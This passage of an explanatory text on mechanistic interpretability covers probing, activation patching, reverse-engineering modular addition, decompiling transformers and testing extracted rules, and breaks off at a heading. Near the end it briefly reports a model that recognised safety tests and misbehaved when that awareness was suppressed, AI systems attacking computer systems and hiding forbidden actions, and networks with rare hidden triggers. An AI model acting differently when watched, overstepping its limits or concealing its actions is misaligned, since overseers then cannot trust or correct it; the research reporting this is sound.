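The first probe of the switch network correctly read "at least two are on" from the network, even though the network computes something else. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed the same problem in language models. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense was useless for the task. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word representations the models started with. When the researchers started with random representations instead, accuracy fell to 60–63%.

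Activation patching tests whether a model uses a fact by changing the activations and watching the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The right answer is "Paris".
2. **Corrupted run.** Give it "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
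3. **Patched run.** Give it the Colosseum text again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. To measure smaller effects, let D be the output score of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The effect of the patch is

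(D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result.

In the switch network with all three switches on, copying h₂ = 0 from a run with two switches on changes the output from 0 to 2. This confirms that h₂ keeps the answer at "no". But the patch also puts the network in a state that no input produces, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0. The same can happen in a large model, and it is one way these methods can produce false findings.

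*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the answer needs that component. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting just one leaves the answer unchanged, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. If the answer needs both, restoring just one has no effect. An analyst who does not know how the components are connected should therefore patch in both directions.

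A patch can also change a single direction instead of a whole component. In the Othello model, Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to flip the owner of a square. The model's predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without this change.

Deleting a probe's direction is a less reliable test. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the fact in every case checked. Models can store the same fact in more than one place. If the activations are (y, y) and someone deletes the first copy, a model that uses the first copy fails even though the fact is still there, and a model that uses the second still works even though it needs the fact. Jiang instead removed directions one after another until linear probes could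 no longer recover the fact. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

### Overwriting a row, a column and a box

Kniazev and Fijalkow overwrote directions instead of deleting them. They collected 300 board states at the end of the clues, each paired with the next state, in which one more cell had been filled with some digit d. Into the activations x of the earlier state, they copied three values from the activations x₂ of the later one:

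x′ = x + Σ (ŵ · x₂ − ŵ · x) ŵ

The sum adds the probe directions for digit d in the cell's row, column and box, each scaled to length 1. After the patch, the activations in effect record that d is already in that row, column and box, but otherwise still describe the earlier board. If the model uses this record, it should stop proposing d for that cell.

Patching layer 4 lowered the average output score of the model's original top move from 16.8 to −7.9, which cuts that move's odds relative to an unaffected move by a factor of more than 50 billion. The top choice changed in over 99% of cases. In 73% of cases, the new top choice was a legal move on the original board, so the patch had not simply scrambled the model's state.

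The 99% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the top choice also changed in 95% to 99% of cases when the researchers patched the earliest layers, where the exact record has not yet formed. The solver picks at random among equally good moves, so the trained model often spreads its probability over several, and even a modest change can alter which one ranks first. The size of the drop is more informative, at 9 to 15 points in the three earliest layers and 19 to 25 in the other five. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not report what happens when they change random directions by the same amount, or the directions for a different digit, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is specific to the digit in question.

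The researchers did include a comparison when they studied the parts of the model that enforce the rules. The attention step in each layer consists of several "heads". Some heads in the middle layers concentrate on one box, or on three neighbouring rows or columns, and lower the scores of digits already present there. The researchers replaced the output of three such heads with its average over many puzzles. The scores of illegal moves rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points in the head's own region and fell slightly in a similar region elsewhere, which served as the comparison.

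### Neurons that choose the cell

The most complete result is for naked singles. Just before the last group of neurons in the final layer, the model already ranks the correct digit for such a cell first among the nine digits in 98.8% of cases, but it still has to choose which cell to fill.

Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for neurons whose activation was much higher when a particular cell had exactly one candidate than when it had any other number. They found 91, covering all 81 cells. Ten cells have two neurons each, and the rest have one. When such a neuron fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount and leaves other cells almost untouched. The correct digit already had the highest score of the nine, so it keeps that lead and now also scores higher than the moves in other cells.

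To test this, the researchers took 1,000 boards with two naked singles. On each board, they replaced the activation of the neuron (or pair) for the cell that the model was about to fill with that neuron's (or pair's) average activation. The score of the correct move in that cell fell by 11.4 points and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the other naked single rose by 0.7 points. Both scores come from the same run on the same board, so general damage to the model cannot explain the difference. This is better evidence than patching rows, columns and boxes.

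Together, the results give a rule a person could apply: for each cell, eliminate the digits already in its row, column and box, and if one digit is left, place it. They also show roughly where the model carries out each step.

Few networks are this tidy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used small decision trees to predict the activation of each neuron in the Othello model from the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a pattern that makes a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. These figures leave out squares near the centre, where the contrast was weaker. The neurons matter for the patterns that the trees describe,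 but the model clearly has other ways of finding the same moves.

### Hidden singles and backtracking

The naked-single neurons cannot explain how the model finds hidden singles. Suppose 8 is a candidate for only one cell in a row, and that cell also has 2 and 5 as candidates. The solver can place the 8, but the cell has three candidates, so its neuron does not fire. The model has to compare candidates across the whole row to find this move. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not trace how it does that.

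The probes do not trace guessing either. To guess, the model has to find a cell with few candidates, try a digit, detect a contradiction and return to the earlier board. The failed moves stay in the text, so the model must somehow disregard them. Probes could show whether its record of each row, column and box returns to its earlier state after a failed guess, but the paper does not report such a test.

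Shah and colleagues used the same collection of 3 million puzzles and had to discard more than a third because their seven strategies could not solve them. A solver that has only naked and hidden singles must guess on all of those. Kniazev and Fijalkow's model failed on only 2.5% of grids, so if its test set had a similar mix, it must have solved more than 90% of the puzzles that need a guess. One guess may often be enough. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), whose training method Kniazev and Fijalkow adapted, found in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* that naked and hidden singles plus a single correct guess solve about 99.8% of randomly generated puzzles.

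### What the solver's moves taught the model

The model learned to find naked singles from solver traces. In every training text, the solver filled all available naked singles before trying anything else, so the model had to find cells with one candidate to predict the solver's next move. The neurons show how the model finds these cells, but they are not evidence that a model trained without solver traces would learn the same method.

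The traces contained only moves, though, not the candidates for a cell or the digits missing from a row. Training pushed the model towards some way of computing these facts, but the data did not contain the particular record that the probes found.

Shah and colleagues trained a model on puzzles with the cells in the solver's order, and it solved 87% of puzzles. Training on the same kind of puzzles with the cells in a fixed order from top left to bottom right gave 7%, and a random order gave 1%. When they gave the model trained on the solver's order the next cell to fill, the share of cells it got right rose from 94% to 99%, so most of its mistakes came from choosing a cell that it could not yet work out. In the other model, the naked-single neurons select the cell.

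Training a model on a solver's steps does not guarantee that it will follow them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example gave the search steps of A*, a standard algorithm, followed by the final path. The models often produced a correct path after invalid search steps. They then trained other models on search steps taken from unrelated mazes, and these models did about as well overall and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

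The Sudoku traces leave less room for this, because most of the moves are part of the answer and a wrong digit makes the grid incorrect. But the failed guesses do not appear in the finished grid, so the model could write guesses that look like the solver's while finding the right digit in some other way. Checking whether it does this would require patching the model in the middle of a failed guess.

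## Working out the algorithm from the weights

Kniazev and Fijalkow traced how their Sudoku model finds naked singles, but not how it finds hidden singles or recovers from a wrong guess. Researchers have traced the whole calculation, from input to output, for a simpler task called modular addition. The sum of a and b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. Clocks work this way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

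### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a transformer that adds modulo 113. The model takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign as input, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all of the others correctly.

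Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56. Each token has its own list of 128 values, called an embedding, that the network learns during training. The first clue to the network's method was a repeating pattern in these embeddings. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves, and found that the embeddings consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles over 113 numbers. Later parts of the network used five of the six frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

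The network's algorithm has four steps:

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** For frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, and give the number a the angle wa. Adding 113 to a adds exactly k full turns, which leaves the angle unchanged, so the wrap-around needs no separate step. The network looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa) in its embeddings.

2. **Add the two angles**, using two identities from school trigonometry:

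   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

   The attention heads and neurons carry out these multiplications approximately.

3. **Score every possible answer c** with a third identity:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can hold them and this step is a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113, which makes the angle a whole number of turns.

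4. **Add up the scores from the five frequencies** and choose the c with the highest total.

Take 100 + 30 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the angle for 100 is 140.2° and the angle for 30 is 258.1°, leaving out full turns. Step 2 gives

cos = (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98) = 0.79

sin = (0.64)(−0.21) + (−0.77)(−0.98) = 0.62

These belong to an angle of 38.2°, which is also the angle for 17, so 17 scores 1. But frequency 14 alone barely separates 17 from 25, because adding 8 to a number turns its angle by 112/113 of a full circle, almost back to where it started. As a result, 25 scores 0.998. The other frequencies are needed to separate the two numbers clearly.

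| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than the answer 33, whose total is about half that of 17. The scores depend only on a + b − c, so the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one is the same for every pair of numbers. The table gives every frequency equal weight, whereas the researchers fitted a separate weight to each.

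### Checking the algorithm against the network

The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by replacing the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Accuracy did not change, and the loss, which was already tiny, rose by 3%. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%.

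The neurons pass their results to the output along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers removed those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so nothing useful was left.

Loss fell when the researchers deleted everything except the five frequencies, so the rest of the network was adding noise. This means the formula does the task slightly better than the network it came from.

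Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues explain *grokking*, the network's delayed improvement on pairs outside its training data. The network soon got every training pair right but kept failing on the others, and its test accuracy rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers measured how much the network depended on the five frequencies at each stage. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method gradually took over, but the losses on training and test pairs stayed flat, so the change wasn't visible in either. Test performance jumped only when the memorised answers faded from the weights.

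### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found that similar networks can learn a different one. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that every token always got equal weight.

The difference matters because the clock algorithm has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies one token's values by weights calculated from another token. Fixed attention can only add the two embeddings.

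Both networks arranged the numbers around circles. The network with fixed attention, however, took the point halfway between the two numbers:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets gives a direction that depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, though at different distances from the centre and sometimes on opposite sides of it. To find the answer, the network has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around these lines are shaped like pizza slices.

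Points on opposite sides of the centre must count as the same line, and absolute values take care of that. Two ReLU units are enough to compute one, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, for example, |x| − |y| is positive when the line is closer to horizontal and negative when it is closer to vertical, whichever side the point is on. By combining measurements like this one, the network can recover the full angle w(a + b) and score each answer c by

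|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score with an extra factor in front. The factor is the same for every c, so it does not change which answer scores highest unless it is zero, which happens when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12.

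With an odd modulus such as 59, some pairs of numbers are nearly, though never exactly, opposite on a circle, and their scores are so weak that small errors can change the answer. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of pairs right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. The network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three circles.

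### Telling the two apart

The clock and pizza algorithms both give right answers, so Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores the networks assigned to those answers to tell which algorithm each network used. In a pizza network, the score of the right answer should fall as the two input numbers get closer to opposite each other on the circle. It did so in the network with fixed attention but not in the other.

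They also compared the effect of slightly changing the first number's embedding with the effect of making the same change to the second's. In the pizza algorithm, the effects must be equal because only the sum of the embeddings matters. On a scale where 100% means that the effects point in the same direction, the network with fixed attention scored 99.4% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.4%.

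Finally, they fitted both formulas to the scores that the fixed-attention network produced from a single circle. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation, and the clock formula explained 75%. An analyst who didn't know about the pizza algorithm might have seen the 75% fit and concluded that the network was using a slightly noisy version of the clock algorithm.

Both algorithms give the right sum for every pair of numbers, and so does the schoolbook method of adding the two numbers and subtracting 59 if the total is 59 or more. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others whose representations of the numbers did not form circles.

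McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as ways of carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

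Because 113 is prime, it cannot be split up like this, but the worked example above contains a rough equivalent. Frequency 14 gives nearly the same angle to numbers 8 apart, so it narrows the answer to a loose family around 17 that includes 9 and 25. Frequency 35 does the same for numbers 42 apart, such as 59 and 88 on either side of 17. Only 17 is at the centre of all five families. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this kind of growth in trained networks.

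In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) statistically compared hundreds of circuits. They concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention learn the same algorithm, and that their representations have equivalent shapes.

Part of this disagreement is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. The difference between a clock and a pizza matters for predicting which sums the network is most likely to get wrong, because the extra factor in the pizza's score singles out nearly opposite pairs, but it can be ignored if the only question is whether the network adds correctly.

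### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work. Huang and colleagues automated much of this kind of work with a decompiler, a program that turns a trained transformer into readable code. The code is in a version of the RASP language with three main operations. *Select* scores earlier positions in the text by their relevance to the current one. *Aggregate* averages the information from those positions, weighted by the scores. An *elementwise operation* transforms the information at a single position. The first two correspond to attention and the third to the neurons.

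Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, so the activations at any point are a sum of contributions that each took their own path through the heads and neurons. The decompiler gives every path its own variable. An attention head's score also splits into parts that depend on which tokens are present and parts that depend on where they are. The result is much easier to read than raw activations because its rows and columns stand for tokens and positions.

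The drawback is that the translation gets long, since the number of paths multiplies with every layer. When the task was to find the most frequent character in a string, the translation had 56 lines for a one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one.

The translation is exact only under an assumption about layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations at each position. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The division causes trouble because the standard deviation depends on all the contributions together, so the contributions can't be followed separately. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed multiplier can replace it:

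(x − mean) / (standard deviation) × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β

Here γ and β are learned constants, and γ′ is a new constant fitted to replace the division. For example, if γ is 1 and β is 0, normalisation turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). With γ′ fixed at 1, the replacement gives (−1, 1) for the first pair but (−2, 2) for the second. The assumption is therefore safe only when the spread hardly changes between inputs, or when the changes do not affect the output. In these experiments, it usually held for models that kept working on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

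### Pruning and naming

Next, the decompiler removes the parts of the program that make little difference. It puts an adjustable gate on each connection and trains the gates to keep the program's output probabilities close to the model's while closing as many gates as possible. When a gate closes, a constant replaces the value that passed through it. Like activation patching, this is an intervention, so a connection survives only if cutting it changes the output. The decompiler expands and prunes the program in stages to avoid writing out all 16 million lines. For the most frequent character, pruning reduced the translations of both transformers to equivalent three-line programs.

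The surviving lines still contain tables of learned numbers. The decompiler tries to replace each table with a named operation from a library, such as "the same token", "the position just before this one" or "keep only the largest value". It accepts the replacement if the program still matches the model. If no operation fits, it tries to reduce the table to a few whole numbers, or leaves it for a person to interpret.

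In one program for copying strings that have no repeated symbols, every operation has a name. The program first labels each symbol with the one before it. It then finds the symbol whose label matches the last symbol it wrote, and writes that symbol next. To copy D B A C, for example, the program writes A after B because A's label is B.

### A program for matching brackets

One of the recovered programs handles strings of brackets nested at most four deep. At each point in the string, the model has to output which symbols may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. In simplified notation, the program is:

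```
shares = average(all symbols so far)
scores = f(shares)
output = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line calculates what share of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. The function f turns those shares into a score for each possible next symbol, and the sigmoid turns each score into a probability. The conditions in f are:

| Next symbol | Allowed when |
|---|---|
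| Opening bracket | (opening share − closing share) is less than 4 × the start marker's share |
| Closing bracket | opening share is greater than closing share |
| End of string | opening share equals closing share |

Attention calculates averages, not totals, so the program cannot count the nesting depth directly. Instead, it uses the start marker, which appears exactly once in every string, as a reference. After the start marker and four opening brackets, the shares are 1/5 for the marker, 4/5 for opening brackets and 0 for closing ones. The opening share minus the closing share is 4/5, which is not less than 4 × 1/5, so a fifth opening bracket is not allowed.

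This program has two limitations. First, the function f is still a learned part of the network, and the researchers inferred the conditions in the table from its behavior on sample inputs. Second, the program ignores the order of the brackets. After ")(", the shares are equal, so the program would allow the string to end there even though the brackets don't match. This doesn't matter if the string has been valid up to that point, but the program would give some wrong answers if used to check arbitrary strings.

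The models for nesting depths of 2 and 12 weighted opening and closing brackets differently in the average, which led to more complicated programs for the same kind of counting.

### What a 90% match permits

Huang and colleagues apply their 90% threshold to randomly drawn inputs of up to 150 symbols. This standard is strict in one respect, because the program matches the model on an input only if it makes the same prediction at every scored position. If a string has 100 such positions and disagreements occur independently, the program must agree with the model on about 99.9% of individual predictions to reach 90%.

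But errors are rarely independent, and the disagreements between the program and the model may all fall on one kind of input. Suppose the model correctly enforces a nesting limit of twelve, and fewer than one in ten test strings reach that limit. A program with no limit could then pass. An analyst who plans to rely on a program should therefore look at the inputs where the two differ, and separately test the rare cases the rule is supposed to cover.

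### When no program comes out

The researchers trained models on strings shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. On 22 tasks, at least one model still worked on the longer strings. The decompiler found a program for 17 of those tasks, but for none of the six tasks where every model failed on the longer strings.

This pattern supports the idea that a model generalises to longer inputs when it has learned a short program. A model that has learned separate tricks for different lengths has no short program to extract, so Huang and colleagues treat failure to extract one as a finding about the model, not a fault in the method.

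That reading can't be applied to every failure, or nothing could ever count against the method. On five tasks, all of them formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), the models generalised but the decompiler found no program. For the bracket models, it succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, because that model broke the assumption about layer normalisation. It would be odd if depth 3 required a fundamentally different algorithm. There might also be a short program that the decompiler cannot express or reach.

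When the researchers kept the normal layer normalisation in models that did not generalise, pruning still usually made little progress. The assumption alone therefore cannot account for those failures, which makes the researchers' explanation more plausible. For any single model, though, a failure to find a program could be due to either the model or the decompiler.

An earlier system, MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, works on recurrent networks instead. It converts a network's state vectors into whole numbers or bits, which gives a finite-state machine, and then searches for formulas that describe how the state changes. MIPS recovered Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks. These programs contain no leftover pieces of the network like the function f, but the method requires a network whose states fall into clearly separate values.

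### A network that outputs 0

An analyst could have recovered much the same conditions by querying the bracket model, because its rule is visible in its answers. This is practically impossible for a network that the trading firm Jane Street built and published as a puzzle, with all the weights, asking people to find out what it did. The network takes a short text and outputs a number, which is 0 for almost every text.

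A method that uses only the model's answers would extract the rule "always output 0". That rule would get a perfect score on any realistic test set, and random queries would produce no counterexample.

A university student named Alex began with the last two layers. They compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number v and a target t, the network calculates

ReLU(v − t + 1) − 2 ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t − 1)

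which is 1 if v equals t and 0 if v is any other whole number. It adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only when every number matches its target. The last two layers thus showed that some output other than 0 was possible, and exactly what the rest of the network had to produce to trigger it.

Working out the rest took much longer. The network had about 2,500 layers of weights. Alex converted it into a set of equations and simplified them from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but a solver still could not find an input that worked. He then considered what kind of calculation would make a good puzzle and guessed that the network computed a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-size number and is very hard to run backwards. The pattern of layer sizes repeated 32 times, which fitted this guess. He ran the same texts through the network and several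 common hash functions, and the activations in the second-to-last layer matched the output of one of them, MD5.

A random text has roughly a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of triggering the network, because an MD5 hash can take about that many values.

The network's output matched MD5 on some examples, but Alex noticed that the hashes were wrong for texts longer than 32 characters. By matching neurons to the variables in MD5, he traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of a long text incorrectly. Jane Street had not intended this and learned about it from him. An accurate description of what the network computes therefore has to include this mistake, even though its designers meant it to compute standard MD5.

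Alex could not work out the triggering text from the rule alone, and had to try pairs of English words until one produced the right hash. This worked only because the designers had chosen an easily guessed phrase and left hints.

The puzzle was also easier than a trained network in one respect. Jane Street designed it by hand with whole-number weights, so its parts were clearly separated, which training doesn't guarantee. But a trained model could also have a trigger so rare that no tester would ever hit it by chance, and then only the weights and activations could reveal it.

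### Why the successes are small

The addition network, the decompiled transformers and the puzzle network each perform one task, whereas a large language model performs a great many and has more and larger circuits.

The analysts could also recognise what they found. Nanda and colleagues knew the trigonometric identities, Alex could compare the puzzle with published hash functions, and the decompiler has a library of named operations. Nobody has a list of candidate algorithms for explaining a joke or judging whether a legal argument is persuasive, so an analyst would have to invent a description of the algorithm as well as find the algorithm in the weights. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably couldn't be written as a simple RASP program, though parts of one might be.

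Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, was one of its writers. The team was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made, and gave several technical reasons:

- Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, which is known as superposition. Methods that try to separate the concepts leave errors that show no sign of going away.
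- When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so interventions do not give clean results.
- Modern models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so the algorithm behind an answer can extend over many steps outside any single run of the network.

The team also argued that partial understanding is often enough. Its main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in some of Anthropic's safety tests. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had become better at recognising tests. When they subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test to do this.

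Google DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants to judge it by practical results. It does not say that the goal is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but over the past year has moved towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. He mostly cites urgency, because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These reasons would apply even if full reverse-engineering were going well, so Anthropic's change is weaker evidence that it is a dead end than Google DeepMind's disappointment is.

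Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that design flaws and weak tools, rather than superposition, explain why neurons in a well-known image network seemed to mix unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports being able to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the overall argument as a working hypothesis.

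If this holds up, it removes one of the obstacles on Google DeepMind's list. Researchers would still have to turn descriptions of neurons into an algorithm. Most neurons in the addition network had a simple description, a wave at a single frequency, but these descriptions alone do not show that the network is adding. Nanda and colleagues had to find out how the waves combined before they could write down the rule.

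## Testing whether the model follows the extracted rule

A rule can solve the task and fit the model fairly well without describing how the model computes its answers, as the clock and pizza algorithms showed. The weakest tests of fidelity compare the rule's answers with the model's on a sample of inputs. Stronger tests compare intermediate steps, and a proof covers every input.

### Comparing answers

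The simplest test is to run the rule and the model on the same random inputs and count the matches. This can miss disagreements that random inputs rarely trigger, so a program can meet the decompiler's 90% threshold and still be wrong about a whole class of inputs.

Inputs for which two possible rules predict different outputs, such as all three switches on for the switch model, are more informative than random ones, but the tester must first think of an alternative to the extracted rule.

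If two rules always give the same answer, no input can show which one the model follows. To test a claim that the model follows particular steps, the analyst has to change something inside the model.

### Swapping an intermediate value

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching in which the rule determines the expected result. The analyst runs the model on a base input and a source input, then reruns the base input with one intermediate value copied from the source run. The analyst makes the same swap in the rule. If the model follows the rule, its output matches the rule's.

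The corrected switch network computes h₁ = ReLU(s − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(s − 2), where s is the number of switches that are on, and outputs h₁ − h₂. It gives the right answer on all eight inputs. An analyst might claim that h₁ stores whether at least two switches are on, and that the output simply repeats that value.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: three switches on | 2 | 1 | 1 (yes) |
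| Source: two switches on | 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) |
| Base, with h₁ from the source | 1 | 1 | 0 (no) |

At least two switches are on in both inputs, so if the analyst's claim were true, the swap would not change the output. The output changes to "no", so the claim is false, even though a probe can decode "at least two" from h₁ perfectly. In fact, h₁ counts the switches beyond the first, h₂ counts those beyond the second, and the output is h₁ − h₂. This description correctly predicts the output after the swap, 1 − 1 = 0.

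The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the rule and the model agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers estimate this share from random pairs of inputs because trying every swap is usually impractical. But an average can hide a consistent fault. The switch network has 64 ordered pairs of inputs, and if any output above one half counts as "yes", the false claim passes on 61 of them, or 95%. In all three failures, three switches are on in the base and two are on in the source.

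In causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, the analyst swaps values that are interchangeable under the rule and replaces activations that are irrelevant under it with ones from random inputs. If the rule is correct, these changes should not affect the model's performance. If performance drops, the rule has left something out or merged cases that the model distinguishes. In the switch network, the false claim makes h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 2 interchangeable, so scrubbing can find the same fault. But a rule that merges nothing and leaves nothing out passes automatically because there is nothing to swap, so a pass is informative only if the rule is much simpler than the network.

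### Testing each stage of a 2-SAT solver

For a rule with several steps, the analyst can test each step separately and test whether errors build up across steps. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into axioms, or formal requirements, and applied them to a small transformer.

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with two conditions, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". Solving it means deciding whether some combination of true and false values for the variables satisfies every clause. The two-layer model got 99.76% of test formulas right. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 combinations to try.

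According to the researchers' explanation, the first layer turns the text into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons check the formula against various combinations, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

To compare this explanation with the network, the researchers defined one function that translates activations into the explanation's terms, such as clauses, and another that translates back. They then required four things at each stage, allowing a small error rate:

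1. Running the explanation from the beginning gives the same intermediate result as the model.
2. Starting from the model's own previous result, the explanation's next step gives the same result as the model's next step.
3. Replacing every stage so far with the explanation leaves the model's final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing only the current stage leaves the final answer unchanged.

Requirements 2 and 4 test steps one at a time, so they can miss small errors that accumulate. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the modular-addition algorithm comes from such step-by-step tests.

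They tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if the formula is true under any combination on that neuron's list. The other uses decision trees, which also allow for combinations that make a neuron less active. These are the error rates when the explanation runs from the beginning.

| Explanation covers | Intermediate results differ | Final answer changes |
|---|---|---|
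| First layer | less than 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Up to the 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Up to the 34 neurons, simple description | 30.9% | 0.3% |

(All figures are upper limits with 95% confidence. The first layer matched on every test formula.)

The simple description is better at predicting the model's final answers but much worse at predicting which neurons are active. One active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so mistakes about the others often don't affect the predicted answer. The choice between descriptions depends on whether the analyst wants to predict the model's answers or know how it reaches them.

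The results also depend on how the researchers translated between the explanation and the network. They counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but set every active neuron to 2 when translating back. Without this boost, 24.9% of final answers changed under the decision trees and 13.5% under the simple description. How strongly the neurons fire evidently matters, and a list of true and false values omits it. The researchers also treated "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause, which is logically sound. If the order has to match, the first layer's mismatch rises from almost nothing to 85%.

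### Turning an explanation into a proof

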